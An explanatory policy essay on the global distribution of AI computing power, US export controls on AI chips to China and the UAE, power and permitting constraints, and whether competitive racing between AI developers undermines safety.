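Other countries' totals have the same fault. South Korea's 5.1 million H100-equivalents came almost entirely from one unbuilt 3-gigawatt project. About half of the American total of 39.7 million came from a rumoured Meta campus that the dataset marks "Unlikely". The totals for the ten ranked countries added up to 79 million, nearly four times as many as had been sold. China's total was low because the data included few large planned Chinese projects and omitted most of the country's existing chips.

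Readers could have spotted the problem without seeing the dataset. Voronoi (2025), a site that publishes charts, repeated the UAE's figure of 23 million H100 equivalents and added that about 188,000 chips supported it. Each chip would then have to match more than 120 H100s, while Nvidia's B300 matches about 2.5. The chip count was too low because the two largest entries had no chip numbers, only rough estimates of computing capacity based on their power.

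The number of sites is also a poor measure of the US lead. TRG found more clusters in China than in the United States, while Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counts 5,427 data centres in the United States, over ten times as many as in any other country. Most of those are ordinary data centres, and Colossus 2 alone may have more AI computing capacity than thousands of them combined.

### Where the chips are, who owns them and who uses them

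Each country's share of computing depends on whether clusters are counted by location, supplier or user. For example, Oracle provides a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, for ByteDance, which could be counted as Malaysian, American or Chinese.

American companies have growing computing capacity abroad. Epoch AI estimates that an Oracle site in Batam, Indonesia, had 84,000 H100-equivalents in May 2026. Microsoft uses chips owned by the cloud company Nscale in Sines, Portugal, with about 32,000 H100-equivalents in April 2026 and 470,000 planned for late 2027. The Emirati company G42, meanwhile, has capacity in the United States at Lake Mariner in New York state, a site it shares with Anthropic. The site had about 110,000 H100-equivalents at the end of May, several times the known capacity in the UAE.

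Epoch AI finds that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Adding only the two Colossus sites brings the American-owned share to about 74%. That is nearly the same as the share located in the United States, but partly by coincidence, since the ownership figure includes Batam, in Indonesia, and the location figure includes chips in America that belong to smaller cloud companies.

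China's share of the world's AI computing power depends on what is counted. Known Chinese owners held just over 5% at the end of 2025, leaving out smuggled chips, and about 9% was located in China. Adding the roughly one million H100-equivalents that Chinese companies rent abroad raises the share they can use to about 14% and cuts the American advantage from about eight to one to five or six to one. The share they can use is the most relevant to what Chinese laboratories can train. Location matters more in a crisis, because a government can keep chips on its own territory running after foreign suppliers have cut off everything else.

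None of these shares measures how much computing goes into frontier models. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* argues that most of the world's AI computing probably goes elsewhere, although OpenAI's and Anthropic's use is growing faster than the total. Even if construction slowed, the United States could therefore put more computing into frontier models for a while by moving chips from other work. China could do the same in principle, but it has less computing to move and dozens of developers competing for it.

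### The pace of building

Phillips-Robins and colleagues expected America's biggest technology companies to spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, some 2% of the country's GDP, and worldwide spending to be almost $1 trillion. At $670 billion a year, the American companies would spend in ten days what Alibaba promised in 2025 to spend each year on cloud and AI infrastructure.

Epoch AI's list of record holders for the largest site since 2024 includes the following. The last three were projections when Epoch AI drew up the list, but Colossus 2 has since reached the size shown.

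| Date | Largest site | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 | 100,000 |
| February 2025 | Colossus 1, expanded | 200,000 |
| June 2025 | New Carlisle, Indiana (Amazon, used by Anthropic) | 300,000 |
| March 2026 | New Carlisle, expanded | 690,000 |
| July 2026 | Colossus 2 | 1.1 million |
| November 2027 | QTS Cedar Rapids, Iowa | 3.5 million |
| January 2028 | Hyperion, Louisiana (Meta) | 3.7 million |

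The record grew 3.3-fold a year, doubling about every seven months, compared with the 2.5-fold annual growth that Pilz and colleagues measured for 2019–2025. The 3.3-fold estimate is based on only ten data points, and when Epoch AI varied them within their likely errors, the results ranged from 2.3-fold to 5.1-fold a year. Epoch AI also expects a pause, with no site much larger than Colossus 2 before the second half of 2027.

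The largest Chinese site in the same data, Alibaba's at Zhangbei, had an estimated 130,000 H100-equivalents in January 2026. The largest US site had passed that size by February 2025. The Zhangbei estimate may be too high, since Cottier and Bye's later survey did not include Zhangbei among the sites likely to match the 81,000 H100-equivalents at Huawei's Horinger site.

To keep its share of the world total, a country has to grow as fast as everyone else:

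capacity to add in a year = present capacity × (world growth factor − 1)

Stanford HAI estimates that world capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If that continued through 2026, China would have to add 2.3 times its existing 1.8 million H100-equivalents, or about 4.1 million, to keep its 9% share. That is more than four times Huawei's expected output for the year. If China instead added 1.55 million, as much as its official total rose in the year to September, its share would fall to about 5%.

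The required growth is plausible for 2026, since Nvidia's expected output of 23 million H100-equivalents is more than the entire stock at the end of 2025, but it would be hard for anyone to sustain for long. Holding a 9% share of nearly $1 trillion in annual spending takes about $90 billion a year, and more if Chinese chips continue to cost more for the same computing.

The sums are modest for the smaller countries. Russia could keep its 0.01% share by installing about 4,600 H100s, which would cost roughly $160 million at Colossus's price per chip. The UAE's share will grow when the first Stargate UAE buildings are full, though most of the added capacity will serve American tenants.

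### Electricity, permits and neighbours

China generated 10.6 trillion kilowatt-hours of electricity in 2025, 2.4 times as much as the United States. *China's electricity advantage in the AI race* (Yew and Wen, 2026) reports that China plans to add 1,500 gigawatts of generating capacity between 2026 and 2030, more than the European Union has installed. OpenAI calls the difference an "electron gap" and says that the United States cannot keep its advantage in AI if the gap persists. Elon Musk has predicted that China will far exceed the rest of the world in computing, partly because of its electricity supply. OpenAI and Musk both want power for their own data centres, so they have an interest in raising this concern.

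National electricity totals make the US power problem look worse than it was at the start of 2026. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports that all the world's AI chips needed a little over 10 gigawatts. Running continuously, they would use about 88 billion kilowatt-hours a year, or 2% of US electricity generation.

The difficulty is getting large amounts of power to one place quickly. Yew and Wen cite the International Energy Agency's estimate that a transmission line takes four to eight years to build in advanced economies and that waiting times for critical grid components have doubled in three years. The United States also imports many of its transformers, some of them from China.

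Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimated the cost of delay by modelling a 100-megawatt data centre in ten countries over twelve years, including construction, chips, power, taxes and revenue. In their model, an American site is worth about $10 billion over its life.

| Change | Loss in value |
|---|---|
| Opening one year late | $543 million |
| Electricity price doubles | $441 million |
| State tax incentives end | $338 million |
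| Price of on-site gas turbines doubles | $168 million |

Delaying a data centre by a year costs the operator less than a year's revenue, because it buys the chips later and still earns from them afterwards. But the delay costs more than paying double for electricity. This explains why companies install their own gas turbines rather than wait for the grid, and why scarce power has so far made American data centres more expensive without stopping them.

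Permits and local opposition also matter mainly because they delay projects. The model assumes about 24 months from approval to running chips in the United States and 22 in the UAE, before any effect of the war with Iran. The American average depends on places like Texas, where approval is easier than in California. If residents who object to noise or higher power bills delayed projects by a year nationwide, the United States would fall from first to fifth in the ranking, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India. Opposition in a few counties would matter much less, since developers can build elsewhere. China is not among the ten countries in the model, so the model can't show how much China would gain.

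American companies can also build data centers abroad when they can't get power at home. That would lower the share of the world's computing located in the United States while leaving the share that Americans own about the same.

Pressure on the grid will increase if growth continues. Pilz and colleagues found that leading machines' computing per watt rose 1.34-fold each year. If computing grows 3.3-fold a year, power demand would grow about 2.5-fold a year and reach roughly 150 gigawatts worldwide by the start of 2029. Three-quarters of that, running constantly, would use more than a fifth of the electricity the United States now generates. Growth would very likely slow before then, and the American lead would be most at risk if it slowed in the United States first.

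### Chips limit China now

China has much more electricity than its AI chips can use. Huawei expects to make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026. If each used about 1.4 kilowatts, as in Huawei's CloudMatrix machines, together they would need around 2 gigawatts. China's five-year plan implies 300 gigawatts of new generating capacity a year. Two-thirds of the planned growth should come from renewable sources, which on average produce well below their rated capacity, but even a tenth of the total would be more than enough to run the chips.

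In *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Blablová and Rahman (2025) identified chip manufacturing and software as the real bottlenecks. In 2024 Huawei reportedly made 200,000 of its 910B chips, while Nvidia legally delivered about a million chips to China. Fewer than half of SMIC's advanced chips worked, compared with 90% of TSMC's chips made with a comparable process. Among 130 Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024, more than 90% were trained on Western hardware. Blablová and Rahman concluded that China would remain at a substantial disadvantage for at least the rest of the decade.

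The software part of this argument has weakened since July 2025. Meituan has trained a very large model on Chinese chips, and Huawei now probably outsells Nvidia in China. The manufacturing part has held up well, as Huawei's full order books show.

Plentiful power would make up for some of the inefficiency of Chinese chips. It would also let China bring new chips online much faster than the United States could if supply suddenly increased.

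### Taiwan

The United States and China both depend on TSMC, but the United States depends on it far more. Stanford HAI notes that the company makes almost every leading AI chip, mostly in Taiwan. A war, a blockade or a severe earthquake could stop most new deliveries to American data centres within months, while China's SMIC kept making chips for Huawei.

A halt in chip deliveries would stop the American lead from growing but would not quickly reverse it. If deliveries stopped at the beginning of 2027, the United States might have around 50 million H100-equivalents and China between 3 and 4 million, assuming that 2026 followed the recent trend. At Huawei's 2026 rate of production, China would need about half a century to catch up. Under the optimistic scenario for Chinese memory, in which Huawei makes 12–18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, China could catch up in the early 2030s. China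 would also lose its supply of Nvidia chips, and Huawei might lose the foreign memory that part of its output depends on.

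## Should the United States restrict chip sales or encourage them?

Large sales of advanced chips to China would probably shorten the American lead by a few months and do little to hold back Huawei, which already sells every AI chip it can make. That favours restricting sales to China, although the restrictions can be partly evaded and the lead they protect is short. Sales to partners such as the UAE are easier to defend, at least while American companies run most of the machines.

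### Four years of changing rules

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which chips need an export licence. It has changed course several times, but Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a clear long-term trend towards wider controls on the computing that Chinese companies can obtain.

| Date | Decision | Effect |
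|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | First AI chip controls | Ended sales to China of Nvidia's A100 and anything better |
| October–November 2023 | Tightening | Ended sales of the A800 and H800, and covered Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries |
| January 2025 | AI diffusion rule | Set up licensing in tiers for the whole world, mostly from 15 May 2025 |
| April 2025 | H20 licence requirement | Halted H20 sales to China until the administration relented in July |
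| May 2025 | End of enforcement of the diffusion rule | Removed the new limits two days before most companies had to comply |
| December 2025 | H200 approval | Opened China to a chip with over six times the H20's processing power |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review | Set conditions for H200 licences |
| July 2026 | UAE rule | Let approved buyers in the UAE import chips without a licence |
| November 2026 | Remote access rule | Required licences for chips going to foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies on a large scale |

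The 2023 rules also extended the controls on chipmaking equipment, which had covered China and Macau, to 21 other countries under US arms embargoes, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

The diffusion rule was the most ambitious of these measures. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, BIS wanted to keep advanced AI from malicious actors while giving access to buyers who accepted safety and security conditions. The rule would also have controlled exports of the parameters of some AI models. The Trump administration dropped it after protests from industry and allied governments, but BIS did not formally repeal it for another 18 months.

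The delay caused confusion about which older rules still applied. Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, reports on whether Chinese AI companies had used subsidiaries in countries like Malaysia to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips without licences. On 31 May 2026, BIS (2026) told exporters that they still needed a licence to supply any company with a Chinese headquarters or parent. Greenberg Traurig traces that requirement to November 2023, so in the bureau's view it had never lapsed.

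BIS stopped presuming that it would refuse licences for the H200 and began reviewing each application individually. According to Baker McKenzie, the main conditions are that exporters must certify that American customers have enough supply, have the chips tested by a third party in the United States, and check who is buying the chips and who can use them remotely.

### The November 2026 rule

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could often legally rent chips that it was barred from buying. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that BIS decided in 2009 that selling computing through the cloud was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014. The chips stayed where they were, and the customer received only the results of the calculations.

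The new rule leaves most of that principle alone and regulates the chips instead. Anyone who ships advanced chips needs a licence if they know that the chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing to companies based in China or other arms-embargoed countries. BIS sets the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance":

total processing performance = trillions of operations per second × bits per number

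An H100 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives about 15,800 units, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. BIS uses whichever precision gives a chip its highest score. Nvidia's B300 scores highest at 4-bit precision, so about 220 chips, or three racks, reach the threshold. This limit is tight, since Moonshot would have needed more than two years to train Kimi K3 on 760 H100s running at 40% of peak speed.

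Operators can't avoid the limit by splitting a cluster between buildings, because BIS counts data centres together if they share work over a network. The rule also covers chips that an operator bought for permitted customers and later switched to Chinese customers. Operators already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence, or they may face restrictions on future chips.

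BIS separately began requiring licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, except for users headquartered in the United States. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had found a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion in those countries.

### Three bills in Congress

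Congress may soon turn part of this policy into law, which would make it harder for a president to reverse. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported on 9 December that the House had put three chip bills into its final version of the annual defence bill, and that Congress was on track to pass them within days. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, describes their main provisions:

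- The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips abroad. It would also give Congress 30 days to stop licences for other advanced chips.
- The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory checks for AI chips shipped abroad.
- The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines from the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron, after giving allied governments 150 days to bring their own controls into line.

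The H200 is one generation older than Blackwell, so BIS could still license it for China unless Congress used its 30-day window. The argument about selling to China would therefore continue even if all three bills became law.

### The case for restriction

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, made the case for restricting chip sales in *China's AI Chip Deficit* in December 2025, just after the H200 decision. He argues that the American advantage in AI rests on computing power alone, since China equals or surpasses the United States in data, research talent, algorithms, applications and electricity. In his view, selling chips would give China the one thing it lacks. The computing needed for a frontier training run has been growing 4.2-fold a year.

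McGuire considered what would happen if Nvidia sold China three million H200s in 2026. An H200 does arithmetic at the same speed as an H100, so the sale would provide more than three times the computing power of the chips Huawei is expected to make that year, and more than all the AI computing power in China at the start of it. McGuire calculated that Chinese factories could not produce that much before 2028 or 2029. If Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance shared the chips equally, each would have 750,000, enough for a data centre three times the size of the largest then operating. The American record has since risen to 1.1 million, but a site with 750,000 would still be about nine times as large as Huawei's at Horinger.

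Supporters of restriction also doubt that sellers can limit chips to civilian use. A cluster that trains a shopping assistant can later train a model for military planning. Often a single model has both civilian and military uses. Kimi K3, for example, writes web pages and can also attack computer networks, and anyone, including an army, can download it.

Members of both American parties share this concern. In *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), the Republican chairman, Tim Scott, tells Huang that if advanced chips are reaching China, "that door must be slammed shut". Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat, says she has not met a single American who thinks China's military should be free to use American AI against the United States. In *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, Scissors and Wong (2026) of the American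 Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, accuse Washington of knowingly protecting loopholes that China can exploit.

### The case for selling

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has long argued that the controls mainly hurt American companies. In May 2025 he called them a failure and said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% in four years. His main concern is keeping Chinese developers on Nvidia's chips so that American technology stays the standard. If they can't buy those chips, he argues, they will write their software for Huawei's and improve Huawei's tools as they go.

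The success of Chinese open-weight models makes this argument stronger than it was in 2025. Companies worldwide download those models, and if the models came to run best on Huawei's chips, foreign customers would have a reason to buy those chips once Huawei could supply them. Lutnick made the commercial version of the argument in July 2025, when he said the United States should sell enough for Chinese developers to get "addicted" to American technology, while withholding its best chips.

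Sellers also point out that revenue from China pays for American research. Before the controls, China provided 20–25% of Nvidia's revenue, according to McGuire. Faisal puts Nvidia's recent Chinese sales at $2.4 billion in a quarter, all from less advanced chips. That is a small fraction of its worldwide data-centre revenue. But Nvidia can barely meet American demand, so chips sold to China would mostly replace sales to other customers. The lost revenue would matter much more if the AI boom ended and Nvidia had chips it couldn't sell.

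The last argument for chip sales is that competition from Nvidia would slow the growth of Chinese chipmakers. McGuire reports that concern about Huawei becoming a serious competitor helped drive the White House's H200 decision. Even when it announced the November 2026 restrictions, BIS (2026) said that the United States was committed to promoting the worldwide adoption of American technology.

Nvidia has lobbied hard for this position. In 2025 it led an effort that removed a similar measure, the Gain AI Act, from the defence bill. In September 2026, *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026) reported that Nvidia and its American rival AMD were asking the administration to remove or soften the new provisions. Nvidia's financial interest is a good reason to check its argument against what happened in 2026, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

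### Would Nvidia's chips slow Huawei down?

Huawei did well in 2026 while Nvidia sold little in China, as advocates of chip sales would predict. McGuire had expected Huawei to make about a million AI chips that year, or two million under assumptions he called very aggressive. Epoch AI later estimated 1.5 million, halfway between the two. Huawei also brought forward its next training chip.

It is less clear that Nvidia's absence caused this growth. Shortages of memory and logic dies limited Huawei's output, and its customers wanted far more chips than it could deliver. If they could also have bought H200s, Huawei would probably have sold as many chips, but at lower prices. Lower profits could slow its suppliers' expansion later in the decade, but China already guarantees a market by requiring state-supported data centres to use Chinese chips.

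The Chinese government also affects whether developers stay with American chips. It blocked the H200 early in 2026, just after Washington had cleared it. McGuire had thought China's earlier refusal of the H20 was almost certainly a negotiating tactic to get better chips. That was reasonable at the time, but China was then offered a much better chip and bought few. At Colossus's price per chip, Nvidia's H200 revenue from China in the quarter to July would cover only about 25,000 chips. Nvidia has since stopped selling licensed H200s. China may be holding out for Blackwell, but it seems more likely that its government wants a domestic chip industry enough to accept a shortage.

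A government could also combine chip sales with strict controls on chipmaking machines. This would be the most coherent version of the sellers' policy, because Nvidia would take business away from Huawei while Huawei's suppliers struggled to improve. The MATCH Act would provide the equipment controls. ASML would lose some revenue, since it expects about 20% of its 2026 revenue to come from China.

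### How many months are the chips worth?

The formula for the expected lag between two laboratories with unequal computing also gives a rough value for extra chips. Chinese companies had access to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents in early 2026, including those they rented abroad. Three million H200s would have raised this to 5.8 million. The extra chips would have been worth eight months of progress if efficiency improves threefold a year, or four months if it improves tenfold. The best Chinese models were about four to eight months behind the best American ones in 2026, so by this calculation the sale could have closed most of the gap.

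Eight months is probably too high, and a gain of a few months seems more plausible. The same formula overestimated how long Moonshot would need to catch up with GPT-5, probably because Chinese laboratories partly make up for missing chips in other ways. More chips would add less to a laboratory that already has good substitutes. Dozens of companies would also share the chips and use many of them to serve customers.

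People who favour selling can fairly say that a lead of a few months is a small return for giving up a large market, but a few months can matter a great deal in such a fast-moving field. Kimi K3 was only a few months behind the top American models, but scored less than half as well on the joint British and American test of hacking ability. Computing power also determines how many copies of a model a country can run, for its army as well as its companies, which an index of model quality doesn't measure.

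### Can anyone enforce the conditions?

Epoch AI estimates that, despite the controls, smuggled chips made up roughly a third of the computing power inside China at the end of 2025. Huang acknowledged the smuggling for the first time at the Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He maintained that Nvidia itself had complied with the rules, according to Mollman and Feldman's *Jensen Huang hearing* (2026).

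Much of the hearing concerned Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud company at the centre of one of the largest alleged smuggling cases. Johnson cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia. US prosecutors are investigating whether Megaspeed helped smuggle chips to China, which it denies. If the allegations are true, a single customer moved a very large number of chips before anyone stopped it, and Nvidia's checks failed.

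Smuggling is a weaker argument for legal sales than it seems. Epoch AI's central estimate for all chips smuggled through the end of 2025 is 660,000 H100-equivalents, less than a quarter of the computing power that legal sales of three million H200s would have supplied in a single year. Smugglers also charge more and can't offer Nvidia's support.

Legal sales are also hard to police, because American officials can do little to monitor a chip once it is in a Chinese data centre. BIS can ask an exporter to check the buyer before shipment, but it has no practical way to find out later whether the buyer has lent the chip to a military institute.

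Rented computing should be easier to control than either, because the operator has a continuing contract, can see how much computing each customer uses and can switch it off. But customers can hide behind shell companies. Operators break the rule only if they know whom they are serving, although BIS requires them to investigate their customers' direct and indirect owners. Operators may also challenge some of the bureau's claims about the legality of past rentals, which Morrison Foerster considers contestable. Still, Moonshot seems to expect the rule to work, since it reportedly warned that losing its foreign computing would delay its models.

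Tracking would help most with chips that go missing outside China. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require foreign "neoclouds", small cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, to install software that can locate processors for US government audits. A smuggler could disconnect the machine or tamper with the software, but if a chip stopped reporting, investigators would at least know where to start. The Chip Security Act would make some form of tracking or stock-checking compulsory, rather than leaving the decision to Nvidia.

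### Partners such as the UAE

The best argument for selling chips to the UAE is that it can build data centres quickly. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a new 100-megawatt data centre earns nearly $200 million a month at full capacity, and that the UAE builds slightly faster than the United States. They argue that no democracy, not even the United States, can build the world's AI infrastructure alone. The UAE also brings capital, has promised to invest in American data centres, and agreed to cut its AI ties with China in return for chips.

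Another common argument for such deals, that a country refused American chips will turn to Huawei, is unconvincing for now. McGuire found no large AI cluster outside China that a Chinese company owned and ran, and Huawei has since postponed its wider sales abroad. McGuire also calculated that the 35,000 Nvidia chips approved for the UAE in 2025 had half the processing power of all the AI chips Huawei made in China that year. The UAE has no other supplier on this scale, so Washington can insist on strict conditions.

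The oldest objection to selling chips to the UAE is that they could be diverted to China, given G42's past links with Chinese companies. However, the largest known smuggling cases ran through Southeast Asia, and American companies will operate most of the Abu Dhabi campus. The November rule applies worldwide, so an operator in Abu Dhabi would also need a licence to provide significant computing to Chinese customers.

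Leverage is a harder problem, because Washington's main threat is to stop future supplies and that threat weakens as the buyer needs less. A country with 250,000 H100-equivalents, about what the first two campus buildings could hold, still needs a great deal from Washington, but one with 5 gigawatts of chips would have more room to refuse American demands, at least until its hardware aged. This is a good reason to approve the campus in stages, with each approval depending on how well the UAE has kept its promises.

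The war with Iran has made it much easier to see the physical risk to chips in Abu Dhabi, which is within range of Iranian missiles. In the model built by Phillips-Robins and colleagues, a war that delayed Emirati projects by 18 months would drop the UAE to fourth place among the ten countries they compare, not counting any damage to finished buildings. American companies can accept that risk for chips that serve users in the region, but it would be unwise to put a large share of their training capacity there.

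Phillips-Robins and colleagues also object to relying on the Gulf on political grounds. They want the centre of AI development to stay in democracies, because they expect the countries that host the data centres to influence who controls AI and what values it contains. The UAE is not a democracy, and current US policy treats it better than it treats Brazil.

### Does racing itself cause accidents?

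Both sides of the argument about chip sales usually assume that the United States should try to win a race. Scott told the Senate hearing that there would be a winner and that "losing this race is not an option". Some AI safety researchers think the race itself is dangerous, because a developer that fears losing will skip tests and release systems it doesn't understand.

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, then at Oxford University, turned this idea into a simple model in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Two teams compete to build a very powerful AI, and each can move faster by taking fewer precautions. The winner avoids disaster with a probability equal to its safety level, from 0 to 1. If each team knows how capable the other is, then:

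leader's safety level = lead ÷ enmity (but never more than 1)

A lead of 1 equals all the ground a team could gain by skipping every precaution. Enmity is 0 if a team doesn't mind the other winning, and 1 if it considers that as bad as a disaster. The leader can take precautions only up to the point where its rival would find it worthwhile to skip precautions and overtake. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4. Doubling the lead to 0.4 raises the safety level to 0.8, but if enmity also doubles to 1, the safety level returns to 0.4.

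Chip controls could affect both numbers. They lengthen the American lead, which in this model allows more caution, but they also give China a reason to see the contest as a struggle for survival. Nobody has measured either effect on safety well, so the model is more useful for identifying risks than for choosing a policy.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues reply that it matters who leads. They argue that authoritarian governments are more likely to suppress dissent and hide failures, so catastrophic accidents would be more likely if such governments led the race. They say democracies need to move ahead relative to others without speeding up the whole buildout, and they recommend joint safety research and common standards for reporting incidents. Restricting chip sales fits that aim fairly well, since it slows China without requiring anyone else to go faster.

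This reply depends on American companies using their lead to be careful. But they also race one another, often with smaller gaps than the one between them and China, so a longer lead over China would not by itself give OpenAI or Anthropic time for more testing. Domestic regulation might give them that time. Warren told the hearing that she wanted to rein in "unlimited development" of AI at home while keeping American chips from China, and the two goals are compatible.

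An agreement between the United States and China to slow down together would reduce the pressure on both, but each would have to check how much computing power the other was using. Location tracking on American chips could help, but it would be no use for Huawei's chips, so the agreement would be harder to verify as China's own chip industry grows.
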